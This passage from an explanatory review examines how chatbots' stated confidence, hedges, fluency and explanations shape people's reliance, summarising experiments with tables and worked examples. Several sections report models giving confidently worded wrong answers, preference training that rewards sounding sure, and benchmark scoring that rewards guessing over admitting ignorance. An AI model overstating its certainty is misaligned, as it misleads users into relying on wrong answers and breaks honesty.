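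In a further experiment, people saw whole answers and learned after each of 50 questions whether they had been right to rely on the model. One group, for whom strong wording always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, made the right choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Even on the last 30 questions, where the wording was reliable again, this group made the right choice only 86% of the time. A third group, which saw five hedged right answers instead, recovered to 98%. With 25 people per group, the exact figures are uncertain, but a few confident mistakes may make wording less useful to people even after it becomes reliable again.

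### Why training might make models sound sure

Zhou and colleagues trace the overconfidence to preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Models that had not yet gone through this training used more hedges than strong wording, while models that had gone through it used more strong wording than hedges.

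The researchers also tested a publicly available reward model on questions paired with only the opening words of an answer. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Because the openings contained no answers, the hedged ones can't have scored badly for being wrong.

The human ratings behind the reward model show a weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strong wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts, so people seem to have disliked hedging more than they liked certainty. They may also have rejected some hedged texts because their content was worse.

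Preference training may also affect a model's internal confidence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart of GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities closely matched how often the model was right before reinforcement learning (the kind of training that uses a reward model), but less closely afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues themselves put more emphasis on how developers score models. Some errors are hard to avoid, because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, their theory predicts that a model trained only to imitate that text will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid those errors by saying "I don't know", but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for that answer. Under such scoring, a model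 does better on average by guessing a birthday at random, since the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

One proposal is to tell the model how sure it should be before it answers, and to subtract points for mistakes based on that threshold. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t / (1 − t). With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should decline. This is an argument about incentives, not an experiment in which models learned under both scoring rules. It also better explains why models fail to admit ignorance than why they fail to hedge, since a hedged right answer usually still earns the point.

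### Confident errors in five languages

Hedging customs vary between languages, so a model that sounds suitably cautious in one may not in another. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three models about 7,500 exam questions in each of English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten sample answers, five confident and five doubtful, to encourage the models to express how sure they were. Speakers of each language rated how strong GPT-4o's wording was, and programs trained on their ratings rated the wording of the other two, both Llama models.

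GPT-4o was wrong in about 19% of all its English answers but in 11% of the strongly worded ones, so its strongly worded answers were somewhat more accurate. In the other languages, it was wrong in 15–18% of its strongly worded answers. The Llama models' accuracy did not differ significantly with wording, and the larger Llama model was wrong in 36% of its strongly worded English answers.

To find out what people would do with such wording, the researchers recruited 45 people for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with the start of a model's answer, half of them in each language, and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. Multiplying how often they relied on strong wording by how often GPT-4o's strong wording was wrong gives an estimate of risk. For English:

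66.34% × 11.26% = 7.47%

So out of 1,000 strongly worded English answers, about 113 would be wrong and people would rely on about 75 of those.

| Language | People relied on strong wording | GPT-4o's strong wording was wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.47% |
| French | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.71% |
| German | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.55% |
| Japanese | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.72% |

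The Japanese figure is surprising because GPT-4o was more cautious in Japanese, hedging in 59% of its answers. The same bilingual people still relied on it more in Japanese than in English, whether its wording was weak, moderate or strong. Rathi and colleagues point out that Japanese speakers commonly use phrases like "I think" even when they have little doubt, so readers have less reason to take a hedge as a warning. Strong wording may also be more persuasive in Japanese because this custom makes it stand out. The experiment recorded people's choices but not their reasons, so it can't confirm either explanation.

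The risk figures are rough because they combine error rates on exam questions with reliance rates on geography trivia. Participants also never saw the answers, so they could not reject one that looked implausible. Reliance varies between experiments too. If people relied on strong English wording 90% of the time, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the risk would be about 10%. The figures apply only to strongly worded answers, which were probably less common in Japanese than in English, so the gap between the two languages may be smaller across all answers.

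### Newer models

More recent models are more accurate, but their wording can still be a poor guide to which answers are right. Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and its ordinary wording scored 0.50 for discrimination, which is no better than chance. The imaginary chatbot that says "75% sure" every time got the same score, but it was calibrated, whereas the confidence GPT-5's wording conveyed differed from its accuracy by 47 percentage points on average.

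GPT-5 did better when asked to state its confidence as a number (0.72), but barely better when told to hedge if unsure (0.53). Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.82 with hedges and 0.49 with numbers. Each model's answers could therefore give some warning of its errors, but almost none in the format that worked for the other model.

A model might also use hedges in its own way, such as saying "perhaps" when it is nearly certain. Users could learn what its hedges mean if the model used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they calculated the model's average internal confidence when using it, based on agreement across repeated answers.

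The model's average internal confidence differed little from one phrase to another. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of these averages was 8% of their mean, so if the mean were 0.8, a typical phrase would be only about 6 percentage points away from it. The meanings of phrases also changed with the subject. A phrase's meaning on one set of questions predicted GPT-5's internal confidence to within 11 points on average for similar questions, but only to within 26 points for a different set. Most models ranked phrases in a fairly consistent order, but for many this came largely from the difference between hedging and not hedging. A user may therefore learn something from the presence of a hedge, but much less from whether it is "probably" or "possibly".

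Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, compared models' numerical confidence ratings with their accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, Gemini 3 Flash's average stated confidence was 89%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 points. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, and the gap was 58 points. The gap would probably be smaller on everyday questions, which models get right more often.

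The researchers also told the models that a right answer would earn 1 point, declining would earn nothing, and a mistake would lose anywhere from 0.1 to 100 points. When a mistake loses 100 points, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question. The researchers then calculated how each model would have scored if it had answered only when its stated confidence justified the risk. With penalties of 10 or more, all ten models would have lost fewer points on this exam, but they would still have scored worse than if they had declined every question. Their stated confidence was useful, but too high to rely on when penalties were large.

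Models released later in 2026 are better at avoiding wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models on factual questions and in effect subtracts the percentage they get wrong from the percentage they get right, with no penalty for declining to answer. At the launch in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best score was 4.8. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis.

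However, a model with a high score can still make many confident errors. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. On this version, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, the most of any model, and had a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong, or roughly two thirds of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the top net score, 54, and gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Those figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Excluding responses that were neither right nor wrong, about 24% of Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's, so Fable 5.1 was riskier to believe without checking even though it got more questions right.

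Developers' own reports are mixed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety and abilities, describes a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. But Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

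The mismatch has therefore shrunk in one respect, because the best models now give far fewer wrong answers for each right one, and some decline to answer much more often. There is little evidence that the wording of their answers has become a better guide to accuracy, although the 2026 studies of wording tested models that newer ones have since outperformed.

### What overconfident advice can cost

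Suppose a woman wants to leave a contract early, but the contract has a clause that charges her for doing so. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the clause is unenforceable. A chatbot tells her it is "90% sure" that the clause is unenforceable.

If she takes this at face value, she can combine it with her own view by multiplying odds. Her odds for B are 0.4 / 0.6. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time whichever option is true, it is nine times as likely to pick B when B is true as when A is true. Provided that its evidence is independent of hers, the new odds are

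(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 mean a probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

Now suppose that the chatbot is right only 60% of the time when it says "90% sure". The correct odds are

(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 1

so the probability of B is 50%.

The difference could change her decision. Suppose leaving saves her $1,000 if the clause is unenforceable and costs her $3,000 if it is enforceable. At 86%, leaving seems to be worth about $430 on average, so she leaves. At the correct 50%, leaving loses her $1,000 on average. Without the chatbot she would have stayed, because leaving looks even worse at 40%. The chatbot's answer was informative, since it should have raised her estimate from 40% to 50%, but she would have been better off without it.

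She would have been saved if she had discounted the advice, as people usually do. Moving a third of the way from 40% to 90% would have brought her to 57%, and she would have stayed. But if the chatbot really were right 90% of the time, the same caution would have cost her the $430, and it would have said "90% sure" in both cases.

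## What happens when the model states more or less confidence

Most experiments find that people believe a model less when it hedges. The woman with the contract, for example, might have stayed in it if the chatbot had said "I'm not sure" instead of "90% sure". But hedging on a right answer can discourage people from following good advice, so believing the model less does not always lead to better decisions.

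### How much wording changes belief

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with real answers from three models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In one experiment, 179 people estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The answers came in nine versions, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. For all three models, each step up in confidence raised people's estimates.

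The content of the explanations may account for some of this effect, because the researchers told the models to explain the uncertainty as well as state it. When prompted to explain uncertainty about a correct physics answer, GPT-3.5 produced a reason the answer might be wrong. The shortest versions avoided this problem because they contained only the phrase and the answer.

People also respond to small differences in wording. In the experiment on capital cities, where people saw only the opening words of an answer, Zhou and colleagues found that reliance ranged from 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" to 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". With 25 participants, each person accounts for 4 percentage points, so small gaps in reliance between phrases mean little. The participants also had almost no other information to use.

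Stated confidence can matter much less when people see a whole answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, maths or medicine. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with a confidence label, a percentage, sources or nothing extra. Confidence and sources had only small effects on what people thought of the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

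The vigilance view instead predicts that people who learn of a mistake will think worse of a confident chatbot than of an unsure one. Sah and colleagues found this pattern with human advisors, but their participants saw five answers before they rated the advisor. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a confident mistake would make him "very mad" and that he would probably stop using AI.

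The people interviewed also differed on what a chatbot's confidence means. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One woman thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

### Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence

Ordinary explanations do little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people judged answers accompanied by the models' normal explanations. The models' internal confidence, measured from token probabilities, distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than people's estimates did.

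| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | People, ordinary wording | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error (points) | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error (points) | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
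| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error (points) | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For the exam questions, the gap arose mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

The choice of questions may have made people look more gullible than they are. The researchers chose questions spread across all levels of the model's internal confidence, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o mini got 63% of these questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from, so someone who knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated it here. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which did about equally well on both sets. It also can't explain poor discrimination, which depends only on the order of the estimates.

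The last column of the table shows what might happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. Nobody in the study used such a model. Instead, the researchers took the estimates from the experiment with nine versions and kept only those where the phrase matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "I am not sure" when internal confidence was at most 65%, "I am somewhat sure" when it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "I am sure" when it was above 75%.

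The researchers chose these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data, which makes matching look better than it would on new data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

Matched wording improved people's judgments about the model but not their own answers, because most of them knew too little to find a better answer. On the exam questions, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The man buying tiles can respond to "I'm not sure" by measuring the wall again, but someone who knows no physics can only guess.

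### Longer explanations

Longer explanations also made people more confident in the answers, and people were least confident in answers with no explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the versions with only a phrase and an answer had about 9.

The longer explanations did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Discrimination was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people used length as a shortcut, as the heuristic view predicts.

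In the experiments with ordinary explanations, people who rated their own knowledge of a subject more highly were not clearly better at spotting the model's mistakes. This weakens the objection that explanations help only readers who know enough to check them, and that most of these participants did not. But these people may have overrated their knowledge, so a test with real experts could still turn out differently.

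### Random hedges on medical questions

An earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), tested hedges on people who could look things up. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw an AI search engine's answers, taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. The researchers picked questions so that four of these answers were right and four were wrong.

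One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", on half of the answers. Another saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
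| AI answers, no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges reduced overreliance from 67% to about 52% without increasing underreliance. Although the hedges were random, the answers they led people to reject were mostly wrong, probably because the hedges prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. People without the AI did best overall, and 93% of them searched, so searching usually led to the right answer.

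The hedges may also have made people warier of the system as a whole. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group gave the correct answer 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that saw no hedges. This comparison comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is only suggestive.

Kim and colleagues suggest that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. The evidence is weak, because accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement more. Agreement fell from 85% on unhedged answers to 71% on hedged ones in the impersonal group, and from 80% to 73% in the first-person group. The groups differed more clearly in their willingness to use the system in future, which was lower with first-person hedges (2.91 versus 3.36 on a five-point scale). Developers who want people to keep using their system therefore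 have a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even if those hedges help.

Showing uncertainty can also discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual relations within a response led people to search the internet less and check fewer links. They seem to have relied on the marks instead.

### Hedging everything compared with hedging the errors

When people can't check an answer, the benefit of hedging depends on which answers the chatbot hedges. Suppose a chatbot that never hedges gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and people accept 80% of each. They accept 56 right answers and 24 wrong ones.

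Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and people accept 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. If the model hedges every answer and acceptance falls to 60%, people accept 42 right answers instead of 56 and 18 wrong ones instead of 24, so they avoid 6 mistakes but lose 14 right answers.

Now suppose that the chatbot hedges only 30 answers, 20 of them wrong and 10 right. People accept 50% of hedged answers and 80% of the rest:

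wrong answers accepted = 0.5 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 18

right answers accepted = 0.5 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 53

People accept as many wrong answers as when the chatbot hedged everything, but 11 more right ones. If the chatbot instead hedged 30 answers at random, it would hedge about 21 right answers and 9 wrong ones.

| Hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
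| None | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| On all 100 answers | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| On 30 answers at random | 49.7 | 21.3 | 71 |
| On 20 wrong and 10 right answers | 53 | 18 | 71 |

The last two rows have the same total, so, as with Ana and Ben, counting agreement alone would miss the difference.

Hedging every answer can still be worthwhile if mistakes are harmful enough. If rejecting an answer does no harm in itself, giving up 14 right answers to avoid 6 wrong ones is worthwhile only when accepting a wrong answer does more than 14 / 6, or about 2.3, times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. The targeted hedges give up only 3 right answers to avoid 6 wrong ones, so they are worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

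### Hedges placed by someone who knows the errors

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared targeted hedges with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person told GPT-4.1 which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. The person could see the target pattern but not the pieces or the board. 210 people in the UK judged recorded moves from this person's point of view. They rated how confident the model sounded and said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask the model to explain or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

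Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | How confident the model sounded (0–100) | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
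| The same, with hedges where the model's own uncertainty was high | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

Both sets of hedges made the model sound much less confident, but only those placed by researchers who knew which moves were wrong helped people tell right moves from wrong ones. With these hedges, people did about as well as those who could see the board. Compared with the description alone, these hedges increased the difference between acceptance of right and wrong moves by 15.9 points, though this result was not significant after the study's strictest statistical correction.

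When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, the difference fell to 10 points. That is lower than with no hedges, but the drop was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that such hedges do harm. The results suggest they might do so by reducing acceptance of right moves more than wrong ones. Hedges cut acceptance from 87% to 49% for right moves and from 57% to 41% for wrong moves. People did not seem to recognise misplaced hedges, even though they could compare the description of the piece with the instruction.

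The model's uncertainty was almost useless for identifying wrong moves in this study. It led to 42 hedges, 29 of them on wrong moves. About 64% of the moves were wrong, so placing 42 hedges at random would have flagged about 27 wrong ones. The same measure of uncertainty distinguished right from wrong moves somewhat better across all the recordings (0.65) than on the moves in this study (0.5, or chance). The experiment therefore shows that poorly placed hedges don't help people. Hedges might still help if the model's uncertainty matched its errors more closely.

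The precise descriptions also helped without changing how confident the model sounded. They added only about five words to each message, yet acceptance of wrong moves fell by 21 points, because people could see that the piece did not match the instruction. This supports the content view and shows that a model can help people catch errors it has not detected, if it gives them something they can check.

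### The same phrase from different models

A hedge can also mean different things when it comes from different models. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 50 people each, which used the same method as the capital-cities experiment.

In one experiment, a confident model used strong phrases, such as "I'm certain it's", and moderate ones, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". An unconfident model used the same moderate phrases and weak ones. People relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when the confident model used them and 57.4% when the unconfident one did. "Pretty sure" apparently sounds more doubtful from a model that often says "certain". Because people never saw the answers, they were adjusting to how each model usually spoke, not judging whether its confidence was justified.

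This contrast did not help the unconfident model much. People relied on it about 41% of the time across all its phrases, compared with 67% for the confident model. They also rated it as less competent, and 40% were willing to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident one.

People also relied on moderate phrases more often in maths (58.5% of the time) than in law (49.6%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect computers to be good at calculation, though participants may also have known less about the maths questions. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by only 1.7 points on average. A single scale of how persuasive each phrase is would therefore be unreliable even within English, and Rathi and colleagues found that reliance on similar wording also differs between languages.

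More confidence does not always produce more trust. In 2025, Xu, Song and Lee reported an experiment in which 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with simulated help from a language model. Medium uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than high or low uncertainty, however accurate the help was. Clues in Codenames are ambiguous, so players may have found complete certainty implausible. They could also judge each suggestion for themselves, unlike people who saw only the opening words of an answer.

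### Whether people respond to confidence or to its accuracy

These results count against the strongest form of the content view, which predicts that wording hardly matters. They mostly favour the heuristic view for first encounters, because people responded to stated confidence even when it carried little or no information. Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, and the puzzle model's hedges were barely better than random.

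But under the vigilance view, people may also trust confidence until they have evidence against it, and most of these experiments gave them none. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) gave feedback to 200 people as they judged, from an AI's stated confidence alone, whether it had correctly said which colour of dots was more common. For one group, the AI was usually right when it sounded unsure and wrong when it sounded sure. In their first ten trials, people in this group called 68% of the wrong answers correct but only 51% of the right ones. They began by following the confidence, as both views predict, and many then learned from the feedback to correct for it.

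That experiment removed the answer's content and gave feedback every time, so it resembles learning a code more than taking advice. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) was closer to ordinary advice in that people saw statements along with an AI's verdicts on whether they were true. It varied the AI's accuracy (54% or 89%) separately from its confidence, which had five levels. But each participant judged only ten statements, so they had little chance to learn how reliable each confidence level was. As the title indicates, people wrongly rejected some confident verdicts that a statement was a lie, so the effect of confidence may depend on what the AI is claiming.

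A more decisive experiment would give everyone the same 70 right and 30 wrong answers, with the same reasons, and vary only which answers the chatbot hedges. One chatbot would hedge 20 wrong answers and 10 right ones, and another would hedge 30 answers chosen at random. As in other judge-advisor experiments, people would answer each question before seeing the chatbot's answer. Half of them would learn the correct answer after each question.

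At first, hedges should reduce acceptance by about the same amount for both chatbots. If people respond only to confidence, this should stay true even with feedback. If they respond to how accurate the confidence is, people with feedback should gradually pay more attention to the first chatbot's hedges and learn to ignore the second's. If the two chatbots' hedges also come to have different effects on people without feedback, those people must be judging the hedges against the answers' content or their own knowledge.

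## Whether fluency, length and reasons persuade when the answer stays the same

If the man buying tiles follows a smooth, reasoned paragraph more closely than "160" stated with equal confidence, the cause could be the prose, the length or the reasons. Researchers know more about how reasons affect people than about how prose does, and more about how people rate an answer than about whether they act on it.

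### Keeping the claims the same

Polished answers usually also say more. A model told to write more fluently may add an example, an extra fact, or a "therefore" that connects two facts, and each gives the reader another reason to agree. It may also drop a hedge. A clean test has to change the prose while keeping the claims and the stated confidence the same. Two versions of the tile answer come close:

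- "You need 160 tiles. The walls measure 5.8 square metres, each square metre takes 25 tiles, and a tenth extra allows for breakages."
- "Tiles for the needing is 160. Of wall there is 5.8 square metres, in each square metre go 25 tiles, and for breakages is a tenth extra."

Both versions make the same four claims in a similar number of words. But the second might make the man suspect that a faulty program wrote it, and he might trust it less for that reason rather than because it is harder to read. Comparing plain prose with elegant prose would avoid this problem and be more realistic, since chatbots rarely write broken English. But the effect would probably be smaller and harder to detect.

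The effect of length is just as hard to isolate. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, but longer explanations can also contain more facts. Adding empty sentences would lengthen an explanation without changing its facts, but readers may notice the padding and dislike it.

### How people rate polished answers

Communication scientists at Radboud University compared eloquent chatbots with curt ones. According to the university's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

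An eloquent, incorrect chatbot could tie with a curt, correct one for two reasons. Eloquence might raise ratings as much as errors lower them, or neither might affect ratings. Testing an eloquent, correct chatbot and a curt, incorrect one would distinguish these cases. If both style and errors matter, the first would score higher than the tied pair and the second lower. If neither matters, all four would score the same. Radboud University credits the fluent language, which implies that style mattered. But a curt answer may seem unhelpful or rude as well as less fluent, and a high rating does not mean that users would have followed the advice.

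A conversational manner can also make false advice more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person picked a question from a list and received a false answer in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One of the false answers was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the answers more credible when the style was highly conversational.

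Liao and Sundar think that a conversational style weakens people's belief that machines lack a human touch. Sundar also says that conversational answers seem tailored to the user's question. If they seem tailored because they address more of the question, the content has changed along with the style.

The researchers also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong. Others had to click a verification button before continuing, could choose whether to click one, or had no button. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked, but they may have been more doubtful to begin with. Comparing everyone who had to click with everyone who had no button would avoid this problem.

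Because every answer was false, any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether a less conversational chatbot would help people tell true answers from false ones, or just make them believe both less.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, came closer to a clean test. They wrote advice for eight personal-finance scenarios in three styles and kept the facts, numbers, recommendation and core reasoning the same. The AI style was neutral and analytical, the expert style was structured and based on principles, and the forum style was informal and drew on personal experience. Each of 285 US adults rated advice for four scenarios. Some saw a correct source label, some a false one, and some none.

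The table shows how the other two styles compared with the AI style, in standard deviations:

| Rating | Expert style | Forum style |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | +0.47 | +0.53 |
| Clarity of reasoning | +0.30 | +0.17 |
| Knowledge of the source | +0.20 | −0.19 |
| Overall quality | +0.27 | No advantage |
| Intention to rely on the advice | +0.23 | No advantage |

People found the forum style very readable, but they thought its source knew less and were less willing to rely on it than on the expert style. They seem to have used the writing as a clue to who was giving the advice. They did not need labels to do this, since people who saw none still preferred the expert style to the AI style on eight of the ten ratings. These results fit a version of the heuristic view in which people look for signs of expertise, but not one in which any fluent text persuades.

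The effect on intended reliance was also small, and these were intentions, not financial decisions.

Even this experiment did not isolate fluency, because tone, structure and the way the advice presented its reasoning all changed together. People also thought the AI version acknowledged risks more than the forum version, although both had the same facts. A neutral tone may make risks more noticeable, or the rewriting may have made them less explicit in the forum version.

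Ratings are also hard to interpret because people may not separate the qualities that researchers ask about. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators score answers from several language models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with qualities such as relevance and consistency, and they relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring methods between rounds, so the denser tasks may not explain the greater reliance on surface features. If people do confuse these qualities, a high credibility score may partly reflect how well the answer reads.

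### Reasons change ratings more than decisions

Researchers can test what reasons add by giving everyone the same answer and showing the explanation to only some of them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did this with 308 people and a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Each of its answers came alone, with an explanation of up to 180 words, with links to three sources, or with both.

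| What people saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Own answers correct | Rating of the justification (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 2.7 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.5 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 4.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.7 |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong because the researchers had picked questions with misleading answers. For each of these questions, fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

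Explanations doubled people's ratings of the justification but raised agreement with the answer by only 11 percentage points when it was right and 5 when it was wrong. Measuring only ratings would therefore have greatly overstated how much explanations persuade. Without sources, people rated explanations for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52).

The answers alone seem to have influenced people more than the explanations did. Fewer than half of the pilot group got these questions right, but 67% of people did after seeing Theta's correct answer without an explanation. That is a gain of at least 17 points, and the explanation added another 11. The comparison is rough because the pilot used different people, but it supports the idea that people often just want an answer. Advice without reasons also swayed people in the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues.

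The design may have exaggerated the effect of explanations. Everyone saw some answers with explanations and some without, so an answer without one could look suspicious by comparison. In written comments, 28 participants said they had rejected answers because they lacked an explanation. People might be less suspicious of a chatbot that never gave explanations. The explanations also made the answers much longer, so length may account for some of the effect. Adding equally long but irrelevant background to some answers would test this.

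### When explanations help overall

Whether people benefit from explanations depends on how often the model is right. In this experiment, adding an explanation to a bare answer raised people's accuracy by 11.0 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. If a model is right with probability p, explanations raise overall accuracy when

11.0 × p > 4.6 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above 4.6 / 15.6, or about 29%. When the answer already has sources, adding an explanation gains 6.5 points on right answers and loses 8.7 on wrong ones, so the model has to be right more than 57% of the time.

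These thresholds treat all mistakes as equally serious. They also assume that explanations would have the same effects with a more accurate model, which the experiment did not test. If they do, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time should usually explain its answers, even though this increases overreliance. As with Cleo, people can accept more wrong answers and still get more questions right.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an older experiment, shows both the benefit and the danger of a model's explanations. In it, 80 people judged claims that other people had written to be misleading. Some had no help, some read passages from Wikipedia, and some read ChatGPT's verdict with its explanation. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, judged about 78% of the claims correctly.

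People with the explanations got 74% right, compared with 59% for people without help. Those who read the passages did about as well (73%) but took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. When the explanation was wrong, people who read it got 35% right, compared with 49% for people without help and 54% for those who read the passages. Overall, people with the explanations would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict.

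No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the drop from 49% to 35% might have been almost as large without the convincing wrong explanations. Theta's wrong answers were already persuasive without explanations, and adding them increased agreement by only 5 points.

### Whether people can tell good reasons from bad ones

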